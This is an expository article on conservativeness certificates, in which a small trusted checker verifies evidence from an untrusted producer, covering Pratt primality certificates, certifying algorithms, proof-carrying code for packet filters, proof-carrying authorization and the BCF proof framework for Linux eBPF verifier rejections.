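# Conservativeness certificates: how a small trusted checker can gate a capable untrusted reasoner

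## What a certificate is, and when checking is cheaper than finding

A restriction that is easy to enforce usually forbids some safe actions. A conservativeness certificate is evidence that loosening the restriction in a particular way would still respect the safety policy behind it. An untrusted party, the producer, finds the evidence, and a small trusted program, the checker, accepts or rejects it. This is useful because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, but finding them by trial division takes many steps.

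Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. Dividing by every candidate up to the square root, about 90, would have worked, but he spent the first minutes looking for a cleverer method, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever method was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which splits into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Someone who is given those two numbers can check them with one multiplication, whether they came from algebra, a lucky guess or a program full of bugs. Pomerance points out that people who factor numbers therefore don't need to prove that their method works in general.

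The gap between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, recounts that Frank Cole needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. In 1903 Cole convinced an audience of mathematicians in a few minutes, without speaking, by writing out the multiplication. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. One multiplication is enough to check the result, but the search took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

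Nobody has proved that this gap has to exist. Factoring is slow with published methods, but those could improve. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing rumours that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, though no laboratory had publicly claimed to have done so. RSA-2048 is an encryption scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 617-digit number. A fast factoring method would make certificates of this kind less useful, since the checker could find the factors unaided, but the certificates would still be correct.

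### Different evidence for "yes" and "no"

No single multiplication can confirm that 97 has no factors other than 1 and itself. Given a list of failed divisions, the checker would have to repeat every one of them, which is infeasible for a number with hundreds of digits.

Pratt found another kind of evidence, which certifies that a number p is prime. It consists of a number x and the prime factors of p − 1. The checker confirms that x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and that x^((p−1)/q) leaves a remainder other than 1 for each prime factor q. For p = 97, x = 5 works. Since 96 = 2⁵ × 3, the prime factors are 2 and 3, and the checker confirms that 5⁹⁶ leaves 1, 5⁴⁸ leaves 96 and 5³² leaves 35. These results imply that the powers of 5 go through 96 different remainders before repeating. If 97 had a factor other than 1 and itself, remainders sharing that factor could not appear among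 the powers, so there would be fewer than 96.

The numbers on the list must also be prime, so the certificate contains a smaller certificate for each of them, and so on down to 2. In Pratt's worked example, the certificate for 47 contains one for 23, which contains one for 11, then 5, then 2, and the full certificate is 18 lines long. Pratt proved that every prime p has a certificate of at most 4 log₂ p lines, so the length grows at most in proportion to the number of digits in p.

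Finding such a certificate can be hard because it requires the factors of p − 1. In 1975 nobody knew an efficient way to test whether a number is prime. The AKS test now does this efficiently, so according to Wikipedia a prime can count as its own certificate. In practice, checking a Pratt certificate still takes less computation than running the AKS test.

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and to coNP if every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Is this number prime?" is in coNP because a factor certifies every "no", and Pratt's certificates put it in NP as well. Often, short certificates are known for only one of the two answers. An example is the question of whether any setting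 of a thousand true/false variables satisfies a given list of constraints. A setting that works certifies a "yes", but nobody knows a form of certificate for "no" that is always short, and most theorists conjecture that none exists.

### Programs that justify their answers

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, or certificate, and a checker examines x, y and w. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) counts more than a hundred such algorithms.

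A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. It is bipartite if you can paint each point one of two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. For example, let the points be the chemicals in a shipment, let a line join any two that react with each other, and let the colours be two storerooms. The graph is bipartite exactly when you can store the shipment without putting a reacting pair in the same room.

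The certificate for "yes" is the colouring, a list of which chemical goes in which room. The checker confirms that the two ends of each line are in different rooms. The certificate for "no" is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Acid, bleach and ammonia all react with one another, so they form a loop of three, and two rooms cannot separate them. The rooms have to alternate around any loop, so an odd number of steps would put the starting chemical in the other room.

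The algorithm needs very little extra work to produce this evidence. It colours some point red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and it records which neighbour each point got its colour from. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the algorithm follows the records back from both points until the trails meet. The lengths of the trails are both even or both odd, so together with the line they make an odd loop.

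Every graph that is not bipartite contains an odd cycle, but the user of the program does not need to know this theorem. The user only needs to understand that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. The theorem is about completeness, and the fact the user needs is about soundness. A checker is sound if whatever it accepts is true, and complete if every true claim has a certificate that it accepts. Pratt proved both properties for his system: no composite number has a certificate, and every prime has one. *Pratt Certificate* gives machine-checked versions of both proofs, and of a bound on the size of the certificates, in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software in which people write formal proofs and a small program checks them).

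McConnell and colleagues require that a witness be trivial to check and that the reasoning from an accepted witness to a correct answer be simple. The second requirement rules out using a full log of the computation as a witness. Each step of the log is easy to check, but the log establishes the answer only if the program is correct, which is what was in doubt. The first requirement rules out a checker that ignores the witness and tests the answer directly, because it would have to solve the original problem again. They acknowledge that neither requirement has a precise definition and that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is partly a matter of taste.

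A good witness can greatly reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted. Mehlhorn and Näher, who developed the algorithm library LEDA, began to treat certification as a design principle after a bug in its test for planarity (whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines). The planarity module has 900 lines of code, while its checkers have 130. Another module, which pairs up as many points of a graph as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Line counts are a crude measure, but 26 lines are few enough to read in one sitting and perhaps to prove correct.

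The saving in running time is less dependable. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but confirming that the list was sorted means reading all of it, which takes much longer than the search. Certification slows planarity testing by a factor of two to ten. As of 2010, the fastest algorithms for deciding whether a graph stays connected after the loss of any two points ran in time proportional to the graph's size, but they produced no witness. The best certifying algorithms took time proportional to the square of the graph's size. A certificate may still be worthwhile in such cases because it gives a reason to trust a particular answer.

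The checker also has to check the right statement. A sorted list does not show that a sorting program worked if half the entries are missing, and a program that can alter its own input can make a wrong answer look correct. McConnell and colleagues suggest that the checker keep a private copy of the input or prevent changes to it. In the warehouse example, the warehouse has to supply the list of reacting pairs, because a shipper could leave out the inconvenient ones. The exact statement that a certificate must prove is called the obligation, and the trusted side forms it.

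The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could let a false claim through. For the warehouse, that includes the checker, the table of reactions, the code that turns a shipment into a graph, and the computer they run on. The shipper's planning software is outside it, however large or clever it is. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the same division in a small teaching proof assistant. Its checker, usually called a "proof kernel", has 234 lines, and the code that searches for proofs can grow without limit because it cannot declare a theorem. Peano Lab also states that acceptance does not establish that the checker's code is correct, that the axioms are consistent, or that the hardware works.

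### The gate as a set

Let S be the set of everything the safety policy permits, in this case every shipment that two rooms can hold with no reacting pair in the same room. If the warehouse does not want to trust a program that works out storage plans, it can fall back on a conservative default and accept only the set D of shipments in which no two chemicals react. Everything in D is also in S, since a shipment without reactions is safe in any arrangement, but S contains many shipments that D leaves out.

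Permission for one of those is a relaxation. The gate admits everything in D, and it also admits any x that arrives with a certificate that the checker accepts:

G = D ∪ {x : the checker accepts a certificate presented for x}

Two lines show that G stays inside S:

- If x is in D, then x is in S, because D lies inside S.
- If the checker has accepted a certificate for x, then x is in S, because the checker is sound.

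Neither line depends on who produced the certificate. It may come from a careful expert, a program that guesses, or someone who wants to get a dangerous shipment approved. An attacker gains nothing by submitting a million forgeries, because soundness covers every certificate the checker could accept, not just typical ones.

The argument does not require the checker to be complete. If the checker is incomplete, some safe shipments have no certificate that it would accept, so they stay outside, as they would by default. The same happens when a certificate exists but nobody finds it, when a hostile producer withholds it, or when the checker hits a time limit and rejects. These failures make the gate less useful, and in the worst case G shrinks back to D, but none of them can push G beyond S.

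So the gate needs certificates only for "yes, this is safe". A shipper who sees an odd cycle can stop looking for a storage plan, because none exists, but the warehouse refuses the shipment whether or not it is shown the cycle. A gate can therefore work well even when only the "yes" answers to a safety question have short certificates.

The argument assumes that D lies inside S. Someone has to establish this, and that work is part of the trusted computing base, so an error in it matters as much as a bug in the checker. The argument also assumes that the written policy is correct, because S contains whatever the policy permits, even by mistake. If the table of reactions omits a pair of chemicals that react, a sound checker will accept a plan that puts them side by side.

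"Conservativeness certificate" is a descriptive label for this use of certificates, not an established term. The idea has had many names. In *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, Edmonds (1965) described a "principle of the absolute supervisor", in which an assistant searches for information that the supervisor then uses to verify the result easily. He added that an easy check does not guarantee an easy search. Sullivan and Masson called the data that a program leaves behind for checking a "certification trail". Blum and Kannan's "program checking" is closely related, but the checker gets no witness and may instead call the program being checked again. Logicians use the term "proof certificates", and engineers who apply the idea to moving machines call it "certified control". In "proof-carrying code", the certificate is a proof that running a program submitted to a host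 respects the host's safety policy.

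## From a safety policy to an admitted program

A packet filter is a small program that examines each arriving network packet and decides whether to deliver it to an application. It works fastest inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, because the kernel can then drop an unwanted packet without waking the application. But code that runs there can overwrite the memory of everything else on the machine, and the filter comes from an application that nobody has vetted.

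In the mid-1990s the standard protection was a conservative default. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) accepted only filters written in a restricted language, and an interpreter checked each memory access while the filter ran. This was safe but slow, and it excluded filters in machine code, even those that never accessed a forbidden address. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, instead proposed proof-carrying code, in which the operating-system kernel would admit any machine-code filter that came with a proof of its safety.

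### What the host publishes

The host, here the operating-system kernel, first publishes its safety policy so that producers know what they have to prove. The policy consists of a precondition, a generator and a set of proof rules.

The precondition describes the state the host guarantees when the program starts. For packet filters, register r1 (a register is a small storage slot inside the processor) holds the packet's address, and r2 holds its length, which is at least 64 bytes, the minimum for an Ethernet packet. Register r3 holds the address of 16 bytes of scratch memory. The precondition also specifies that the filter may read the packet and the scratch memory but write only to the scratch memory.

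The generator is a trusted program that reads the submitted machine code and outputs the obligation, a logical formula stating that the policy allows every memory access in the code.

The proof rules are the steps a proof may use. They cover ordinary logic and the processor's arithmetic, in which 64-bit sums wrap round to zero when they get too large. For example, adding a number to a value and then subtracting it gives back the original value only if that value fitted into 64 bits.

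To work out what the generator should demand, Necula and Lee described an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha processor that checks every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. They proved that a program never gets stuck if its obligation has a proof and the host starts it in a state that satisfies the precondition. The checks always succeed on such a program, so the real processor runs it the same way without them.

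### One obligation by hand

Suppose a filter has to look at byte 100 of the packet, counting from 0. Some packets are too short to have one, so the filter tests the length first:

1. If r2 ≤ 100, jump to line 3.
2. Load the byte at address r1 + 100 into r0.
3. Return.

A real Alpha of that time loaded aligned blocks of eight bytes and needed more instructions for this, but the reasoning is the same. The generator works backwards from the end:

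- Line 3 touches no memory, and this policy sets no condition on the final state, so line 3 requires nothing.
- Line 2 requires that r1 + 100 be a readable address, plus whatever line 3 requires.
- Line 1 requires what line 3 requires if r2 ≤ 100, and what line 2 requires if r2 > 100.

The generator then puts the precondition in front. The part that matters here is that the filter may read r1 + i for every i from 0 up to, but not including, r2. After simplification, the obligation is:

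For all r1 and r2, if r2 > 100 and r1 + i is readable whenever 0 ≤ i < r2, then r1 + 100 is readable.

To prove it, the producer sets i = 100. The precondition then makes r1 + 100 readable, provided that 0 ≤ 100 and 100 < r2. The first inequality is true by arithmetic. The second follows from the length test, because the program reaches line 2 only when r2 > 100.

Suppose the programmer had written r2 < 100 in line 1. A packet of exactly 100 bytes would pass the test, but its last byte is number 99. At line 2 the producer knows only that 100 ≤ r2, which does not imply 100 < r2. The obligation is false, so a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Testing the filter on real traffic might not reveal the error for a long time, because it appears only when a packet is exactly 100 bytes long.

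A filter that reads byte 12 needs no test. The precondition guarantees 64 ≤ r2, so 12 < r2 holds for every packet. The programmer can delete line 1, and the obligation still has a proof.

The obligation covers only safety. When a packet is too short, the three-line filter returns whatever was already in r0, which may be the wrong answer for the application. This does not violate the host's safety policy, because the filter has read nothing it shouldn't.

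### Why the host forms the obligation itself

If producers could write their own obligations, a producer could attach a proof that 1 = 1 to a program that erases the disk. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) has both sides compute the obligation, so that the producer knows what to prove and the host knows that the proof is about the program it received. According to Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, the host must confirm that the proof follows the rules, addresses the host's own policy, and matches the actual code. The host ensures the match by computing the obligation from the machine code it is about to run.

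This also deals with tampering. Suppose an attacker intercepts the three-line filter and its valid proof.

- The attacker changes line 2 to load byte 2000. The new obligation needs 2000 < r2, but the length test still gives only 100 < r2. The checker rejects the old proof, and no other proof would work, because the new obligation is false.
- The attacker changes line 2 to load byte 90. This program is safe, but the old proof is about byte 100, so the checker rejects it anyway.
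- The attacker changes line 2 to put the byte into r4 instead of r0. No memory access depends on that byte, so the obligation stays the same and the checker accepts the old proof. The program is as safe as before, though it now gives the application wrong answers.
- The attacker changes the program and writes a new proof to match. If the checker accepts it, the new program is safe too.

Necula and Lee call the scheme tamper-proof in the sense that the host either rejects an altered program or runs one that still respects the policy. The application has no such protection, as the r4 case shows.

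A digital signature identifies who vouches for a program, but a trusted author can sign an unsafe program by mistake. With proof-carrying code, the host instead has to trust the generator, the proof rules and the checker, which took about five pages of C in 1996. The host also has to ensure that the program's starting state meets the conditions it promised.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine code. They measured the size of each complete package and the time the host, a 175-megahertz Alpha workstation, took to check it.

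| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Program and proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets, the internet's basic format | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP packets, or ARP packets (used for finding hardware addresses), between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port, the number that identifies a receiving program | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

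The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Filter 4 most resembles the worked example. The position of the port number depends on a header-length byte inside the packet, so the filter computes an address from data supplied by an unknown sender. That position can be as high as byte 76, but the precondition guarantees only 64 bytes, so the proof also needs a length test.

To compare running times, they replayed 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. BPF's interpreter was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory operations in machine code. According to Necula's 1997 paper, they were also about twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3.

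The 25% figure is the best estimate of the overhead of run-time checks, because Necula and Lee added the fault-isolation checks to the same hand-written filters. The match was not exact, since the fault-isolation version could read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory however short the packet was. The other two comparisons also include the difference between hand-tuned code and an interpreter or a compiler's output. In addition, Modula-3's types could not express that packets have at least 64 bytes, so its compiler kept bounds checks that a proof can show to be unnecessary.

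The host runs the check once, before the program's first run. For filter 4, the faster running time made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these took under half a minute. The absolute saving was small, however. Making up the 1.71 milliseconds of checking over 1,200 packets means saving about 1.4 microseconds per packet, so replacing one interpreted filter at that traffic level freed roughly 0.14% of the processor's time. The saving would matter more on a faster network or with many filters.

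A proof can also cover policies that memory checks do not express. In another example from the 1996 paper, the operating-system kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a user's program may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Neither fault isolation, which enforces boundaries between regions of memory, nor the type system of Java's bytecode could express this rule. The proof relies on the program's own test of the tag, just as the proof above relied on the length test. The checker validated this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

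### Producing the proofs

Necula and Lee called proof generation the main practical difficulty. Their theorem prover, "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than the checker. When it got stuck, the programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic, such as that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0. The prover stored these facts, and by the time the paper was written it could handle most practical packet filters without help. But any fact that the checker accepts without proof is part of the trusted computing base. In his 1997 paper, Necula admitted that he and Lee had chosen their arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", and he noted that widespread use would require hosts to agree on a common set.

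Loops are harder to handle because the generator cannot work backwards through an unknown number of rounds. The packet-filter policy avoids them by allowing only forward jumps, which also guarantees that every filter finishes. For a program with loops, the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. The obligation is then to prove that the invariant holds when the loop begins, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the memory accesses inside the loop are safe. The host doesn't have to trust the invariant, because if it were wrong, the producer would have to prove something false.

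Somebody still has to find the invariant, though. Necula and Lee had to write one by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of a packet header. The routine ran twice as fast as the C version in the workstation's operating system, and the host checked it in 3.6 milliseconds. Necula and Lee regarded finding invariants as the biggest obstacle to automatic proofs for general assembly-language programs.

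No algorithm can find a proof in bounded time for every obligation that has one. When the prover fails, the producer can add a run-time test to the program, as in line 1 of the example. The test slows the program a little, but it makes the proof easy because the proof can use the test's outcome.

The 1997 paper suggested that compilers, which translate source code into machine code, should produce the proofs. Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, built one called Touchstone for a safe subset of C in which every array access includes a check that the index is within the array. Touchstone removes such a check only after proving that it would always succeed. When the generator later requires a proof that the access is safe, the compiler has already established that fact. So the theorem prover only has to be as good at arithmetic as the compiler,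 and it is usually much better.

For example, a loop that adds up the elements of an array starts its index i at 0 and increases it by one as long as i is less than the array's length. Each element occupies four bytes, so the machine code reads the address a + 4i, where a is the start of the array. A proof that this read is safe needs 0 ≤ i and i < length. The loop's test gives the second inequality, but nothing in the machine code tests the first. Touchstone detects that i starts at 0 and only increases, so it adds 0 ≤ i to the loop invariant.

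Necula and Lee tried Touchstone on eight programs, including image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression algorithm. The proofs were on average 2.5 times as large as the machine code. Compilation took 72% of the total time and theorem proving 22%. The generator and the checker, the only parts the host has to run, took about 3% each. The compiled programs were about 10% faster than those from the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than those from DEC's own compiler, neither of which included bounds checks.

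The programmers still had to add a one-line precondition to three of the programs before Touchstone could remove the bounds checks. In two others, Touchstone had to leave some checks in because the indices came from tables of data, and proving them in bounds would have required facts about the whole program.

The certificates also helped the people writing the compiler. A compiler bug that produced unsafe code showed up as an obligation with no proof, often long before a test run would have exposed it. Necula and Lee report that this caught many errors during development and missed only one, a bug whose output was wrong but still safe.

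Touchstone's automation depends on the source language already enforcing the policy, in this case type safety and memory safety. A host might instead require that a program release every lock it takes. If the source language has no such rule, the compiler can't derive a proof from the language's rules, and the producer has to find one another way.

### Proofs attached to access requests

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applied the same division of labour to access control. Suppose a server stores a lecturer's notes. The lecturer has signed a statement that anyone the registrar lists as enrolled may read them, and the registrar has signed a statement that Alice is enrolled. When Alice requests the notes, the server forms the obligation to prove that the lecturer permits her to read them. Alice sends the two signed statements with a proof that combines them, and the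 server checks the signatures and each step of the proof.

Appel and Felten used higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to reproduce several existing authentication systems within one framework. But it has no decision procedure, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof. A server that tried to work out a user's rights might search forever. Checking a proof remains simple, so the framework requires users to submit proofs with their requests. Users who cannot find a proof get no access, even if they are entitled to it.

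Signatures matter more here than in proof-carrying code because a signature is weak evidence that a program is safe but good evidence that someone has granted permission. These proofs start from signed statements. The proof shows that Alice's permission follows from what the lecturer and the registrar signed, but it cannot show that the registrar was right to list her.

The framework later became known as proof-carrying authorization because it determines what a requester may do, not who the requester is. Bauer, Schneider and Felten built a web system on it in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*. The statements a proof needs can be spread over many machines, so their system includes ways to locate them and to hide parts of a policy from clients who have no right to see them. Maffeis, Abadi and colleagues explain that shifting the work to the requester is appealing because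 the requester may have more resources than the server and may know better which facts the proof needs. In their variant, code-carrying authorization, the server obtains untrusted code that makes part of the access decision and verifies that code at run time.

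## Loosening a conservative default on demand

Applications still load small programs into the Linux kernel, but the old packet filter has grown into eBPF, a general bytecode for networking, tracing and security programs. A component called the verifier examines the bytecode once, at loading time, and Linux then translates it into machine code, which avoids the overhead of an interpreter. The verifier admits a program only if it can establish that the program stays within its permitted memory and always finishes. It gets no help from the program's producer, and it rejects many safe programs. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich proposed using certificates to overturn some of these rejections.

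### Why the verifier rejects safe programs

No algorithm can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, so the verifier approximates. It follows each path through the code and records, for every register, the range its value must lie in and which of its bits are certain to be 0 or 1. If an operation would be unsafe for any value that fits these records, the verifier rejects the program, even if the program can never produce that value.

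Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress) one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first write returns its length, u. The second starts at byte u and may take up at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends no later than u + (800 − u) = 800. The verifier correctly records that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. But when it adds the two ranges it gets 0 to 1,600, because it doesn't record that one number shrinks as the other grows. It then rejects the program because a write ending at byte 1,600 would overrun the buffer.

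Tracking bits has a similar weakness. In *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, Sun and Su add the binary number 1011 to 01?0, where the question mark is an unknown bit. The sum is 15 or 17, which in four bits is 1111 or 0001. The verifier records the sum as ???1, which fits eight numbers.

Some analysers do track relations between registers, including Prevail, which runs outside the operating-system kernel. Cai and colleagues consider such methods too slow and too large to run inside the kernel. They hold the same view of SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of constraints on numbers, bit strings and other data can be satisfied. Any code added to the verifier would also become part of the trusted computing base.

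### From a blocked check to a certificate

Sun and Su presented the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) at the SOSP conference in October 2025, in a paper called *Prove It to the Kernel*. A month later Sun (2025) posted a first set of patches to the Linux mailing list under the title *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. BCF keeps the verifier's analysis as it is and comes into play only when a check is about to fail:

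1. The verifier works back from the register that failed the check to find the part of the path that determined its value.
2. It goes through that part again, writing each value as an exact formula in terms of the unknown inputs. This is cheap because it does not simplify or estimate anything. It also records which way each branch went.
3. It forms the obligation from these formulas. Let P be the conditions under which the program takes this path, and C the condition that the failed check requires. The certificate has to prove that no input makes P true and C false.
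4. Linux saves the verifier's state and sends the obligation to the program that is loading the eBPF code. That program runs an SMT solver called cvc5 and returns the solver's proof.
5. The checker, which runs inside the operating-system kernel, goes through the proof step by step. If it accepts, the verifier tightens its records and continues from where it stopped.

If no valid proof arrives, the rejection stands.

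For the stack-trace program, P is 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and C is u + (800 − u) ≤ 800. The proof cancels the two u's, so violating C would require 800 > 800. The certificate takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which only handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

The verifier requests only as much precision as it needs to continue. In another of Sun and Su's examples, a program adds r0 and 15 − r0 to an address, where r0 is between 0 and 15. The total is always exactly 15, but the verifier's range for it is 0 to 30. Any total up to 15 would be safe, so the obligation is only to show that the total is at most 15. Afterwards the verifier records a range of 0 to 15 rather than the exact value.

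As in proof-carrying code, the host generates the proof obligation itself. But a BCF certificate proves only one fact about one path, and the verifier still checks everything else needed to show that the program is safe. The whole verifier therefore stays in the trusted computing base, and BCF adds code to that base.

### A path the program can never take

A certificate can also show that a path is impossible. Sun demonstrates this with a short program, slightly simplified here, in which w1 is a 32-bit register and nothing has ever been stored in r2:

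1. Put a random number in w1.
2. Shift w1 right by 31 places, filling the empty places with copies of the sign bit.
3. Combine w1 with −134 by a bitwise AND, which keeps a 1 only where both numbers have one.
4. If w1 > −1, jump to line 7.
5. If w1 ≠ −136, jump to line 7.
6. Copy r2 into r1.
7. Return 0.

The program never reaches line 6, which would violate the safety policy by reading a register with no defined content. After line 2, w1 consists of 32 copies of the same bit, so it is either 0 or −1. After line 3, it is either 0 or −134. The program jumps at line 4 if w1 is 0 and at line 5 if it is −134.

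The verifier's range after line 2, −1 to 0, is exact, but the AND in line 3 loses that precision. In binary, −134 has 29 bits that are 1. The verifier records that each of these bits may be 0 or 1 in w1, but it cannot record that they must all be equal. Line 4 determines the sign bit and leaves the other 28 unknown, so the records now allow 2²⁸ values, about 268 million. One of them is −136, which differs from −134 in a single bit. The verifier therefore continues to line 6 and finds the forbidden read.

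With BCF, the verifier instead forms an obligation. Let s be the random number and t the result of shifting s and then combining it with −134. The certificate must prove that no s gives both t ≤ −1 and t = −136. A person can prove this by checking the two possible sign bits, but cvc5's proof had 715 steps and took up 17,244 bytes. Once the checker accepts the proof, the verifier drops the path and admits the program.

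### How many rejections BCF removes

In Sun's tests, BCF made it possible to verify 403 (79%) of the 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about 3 seconds to check. When Cai and colleagues timed BCF's checker inside the operating-system kernel, 98.6% of the certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds, and the rest had a median of 110 microseconds. These times do not include the solver's search.

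The 512 programs are not a random sample of the rejections that developers run into. Sun and Su exposed wrong rejections by compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings, which gave them 1,588 files. They then removed files as duplicates if the verifier had analysed the same number of instructions and states for each. Starovoitov (2025), who co-maintains BPF in Linux, tried to sort many of the files by type of failure and found that many were similar. He asked which gaps in the verifier remained beyond the three examples in the SOSP paper. If a few patterns account for most of the failures, a few small fixes to the verifier might help almost as much as a proof checker.

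Sun replied with more cases from real software. In one, a program tests that a number is at most 499 and later uses its last nine bits as an index into a 501-byte table. The test is on a shifted copy of the number, so the verifier doesn't apply the result to the original and allows for an index of 511. In another, a test rules out the value 6 for a number between 0 and 255. The verifier records the possible values as a range, which cannot leave out a value in the middle, so it later follows a path on which the number is 6. The verifier could treat the two outcomes of the test as separate cases, but Sun pointed out that this would give it more states to explore. He thought that small improvements would not easily fix such cases.

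Sun worked through these cases by hand and asked readers to point out mistakes. One of his arguments has a gap. A program takes a number between 0 and 255, subtracts 4, and continues only if the result is at least 2. Sun inferred that the number must be at least 6, so a later branch for the value 0 could never run. But the program compares unsigned 32-bit numbers, for which 0 − 4 wraps round to 4,294,967,292, so 0 also passes the test. Something earlier in the program may rule out 0, but this argument does not. A sound checker would reject a proof containing the same inference.

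Cai and colleagues later loaded all 1,588 files, duplicates included, and BCF admitted 1,226 of them, or 77%. This is close to Sun's figure, but the files are drawn from the same collection as Sun's, so the result is not evidence about other programs.

Sun's main argument for the design is that the trusted checker has only about 5,000 lines of code, while the untrusted solvers have more than 500,000. He also argues that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier. Each of its 50 proof rules can be understood separately, whereas a new field in the verifier's state can affect how the verifier handles every instruction and how it decides whether it can skip a path. In theory two rules would be enough, and the others mainly make proofs shorter.

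The 5,000 lines don't include all of the new trusted code. The first set of patches also changes about 1,400 lines in the verifier's main source file, largely to trace values and form obligations. If this code recorded an instruction wrongly, the checker could correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. One bad rule is also enough to make the checker unsound, even if each rule is easy to read on its own. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker and used some of them to forge certificates that it accepted. One faulty rule ignored wraparound, as Sun's argument did.

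### The patches in 2026

Sun posted the series as a request for comments, the first of four planned sets. In Sun's patch for the checker, the functions that apply the proof rules are placeholders. Starovoitov said his questions were "not a review yet", and three months later the public thread contained Sun's answers but no review.

BCF does not appear to have become part of Linux since then. Cai and colleagues, reporting in November 2026, had to apply BCF's patches to a test version of Linux 6.19. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, describes a verifier that still both finds and checks its arguments inside the kernel.

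Linux developers have also kept working on the verifier itself. In March 2026 Sun proposed a simpler version of a function that tracks known bits and supplied a formal proof. An update in August redesigned the verifier's error messages. According to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* (2026), a rejection now comes with the relevant source code and the events that led to it. The new messages don't make the verifier accept more programs, but they help developers rewrite the ones it rejects.

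### Moving more of the analysis out

BCF needs a solver at loading time. Proof-Carrying BPF, a 2026 system by Cai and Nagarakatte, avoids this by running a copy of the verifier in the compiler. The copy shows where the real verifier will need certificates, and the compiler stores them in the program file. The machine that loads the program then only has to check them. Presumably the copy has to match the verifier on that machine closely, or the stored certificates would prove the wrong obligations.

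Other designs replace the verifier's analysis instead of repairing it. Nelson, Wang and Torlak proposed one at an earlier Plumbers conference, in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (2021). Their system, Exoverifier, produced general proofs based on a formal model of eBPF in the proof assistant Lean. Cai and colleagues report that these proofs were very large and that the project ended.

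*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) splits the work between three tools. Programmers annotate their C code with the facts a proof needs. The first tool verifies the annotated C, and the second compiles it to bytecode, keeping the annotations. The third, a small proof checker, checks the result and is the only one that has to run inside the operating-system kernel. The annotations let programmers prove more than memory safety, including that a program does what they intended. But programmers have to write them, whereas BCF works on unmodified programs.

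*A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) describes VeRefine, which infers its certificates automatically. VeRefine uses refinement types, which attach a condition to an ordinary type, as in "an integer between 0 and 15". The types are flow-sensitive, so a register's type can change as the program runs. Inference runs outside the operating-system kernel, and only the type checker has to be trusted. If verification fails, the programmer can add type annotations to find out why. In the paper's comparison, VeRefine did better than Prevail on most of the industrial benchmarks. Prevail is a useful baseline because it already tracks relations between registers, but the result does not show how VeRefine compares with BCF.

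Loops give another reason to move the search out of the verifier. The verifier steps through an ordinary loop one iteration at a time, and it stops after examining a million instructions. *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, a report from the Linux news site LWN, describes Eduard Zingerman's work in 2026 on handling loops better inside the verifier. Sun suggests instead that the producer could supply the set of states possible at the start of each iteration, which is a form of the loop invariant used in proof-carrying code. The verifier would then go through the loop body once and confirm that it leads back into that set.

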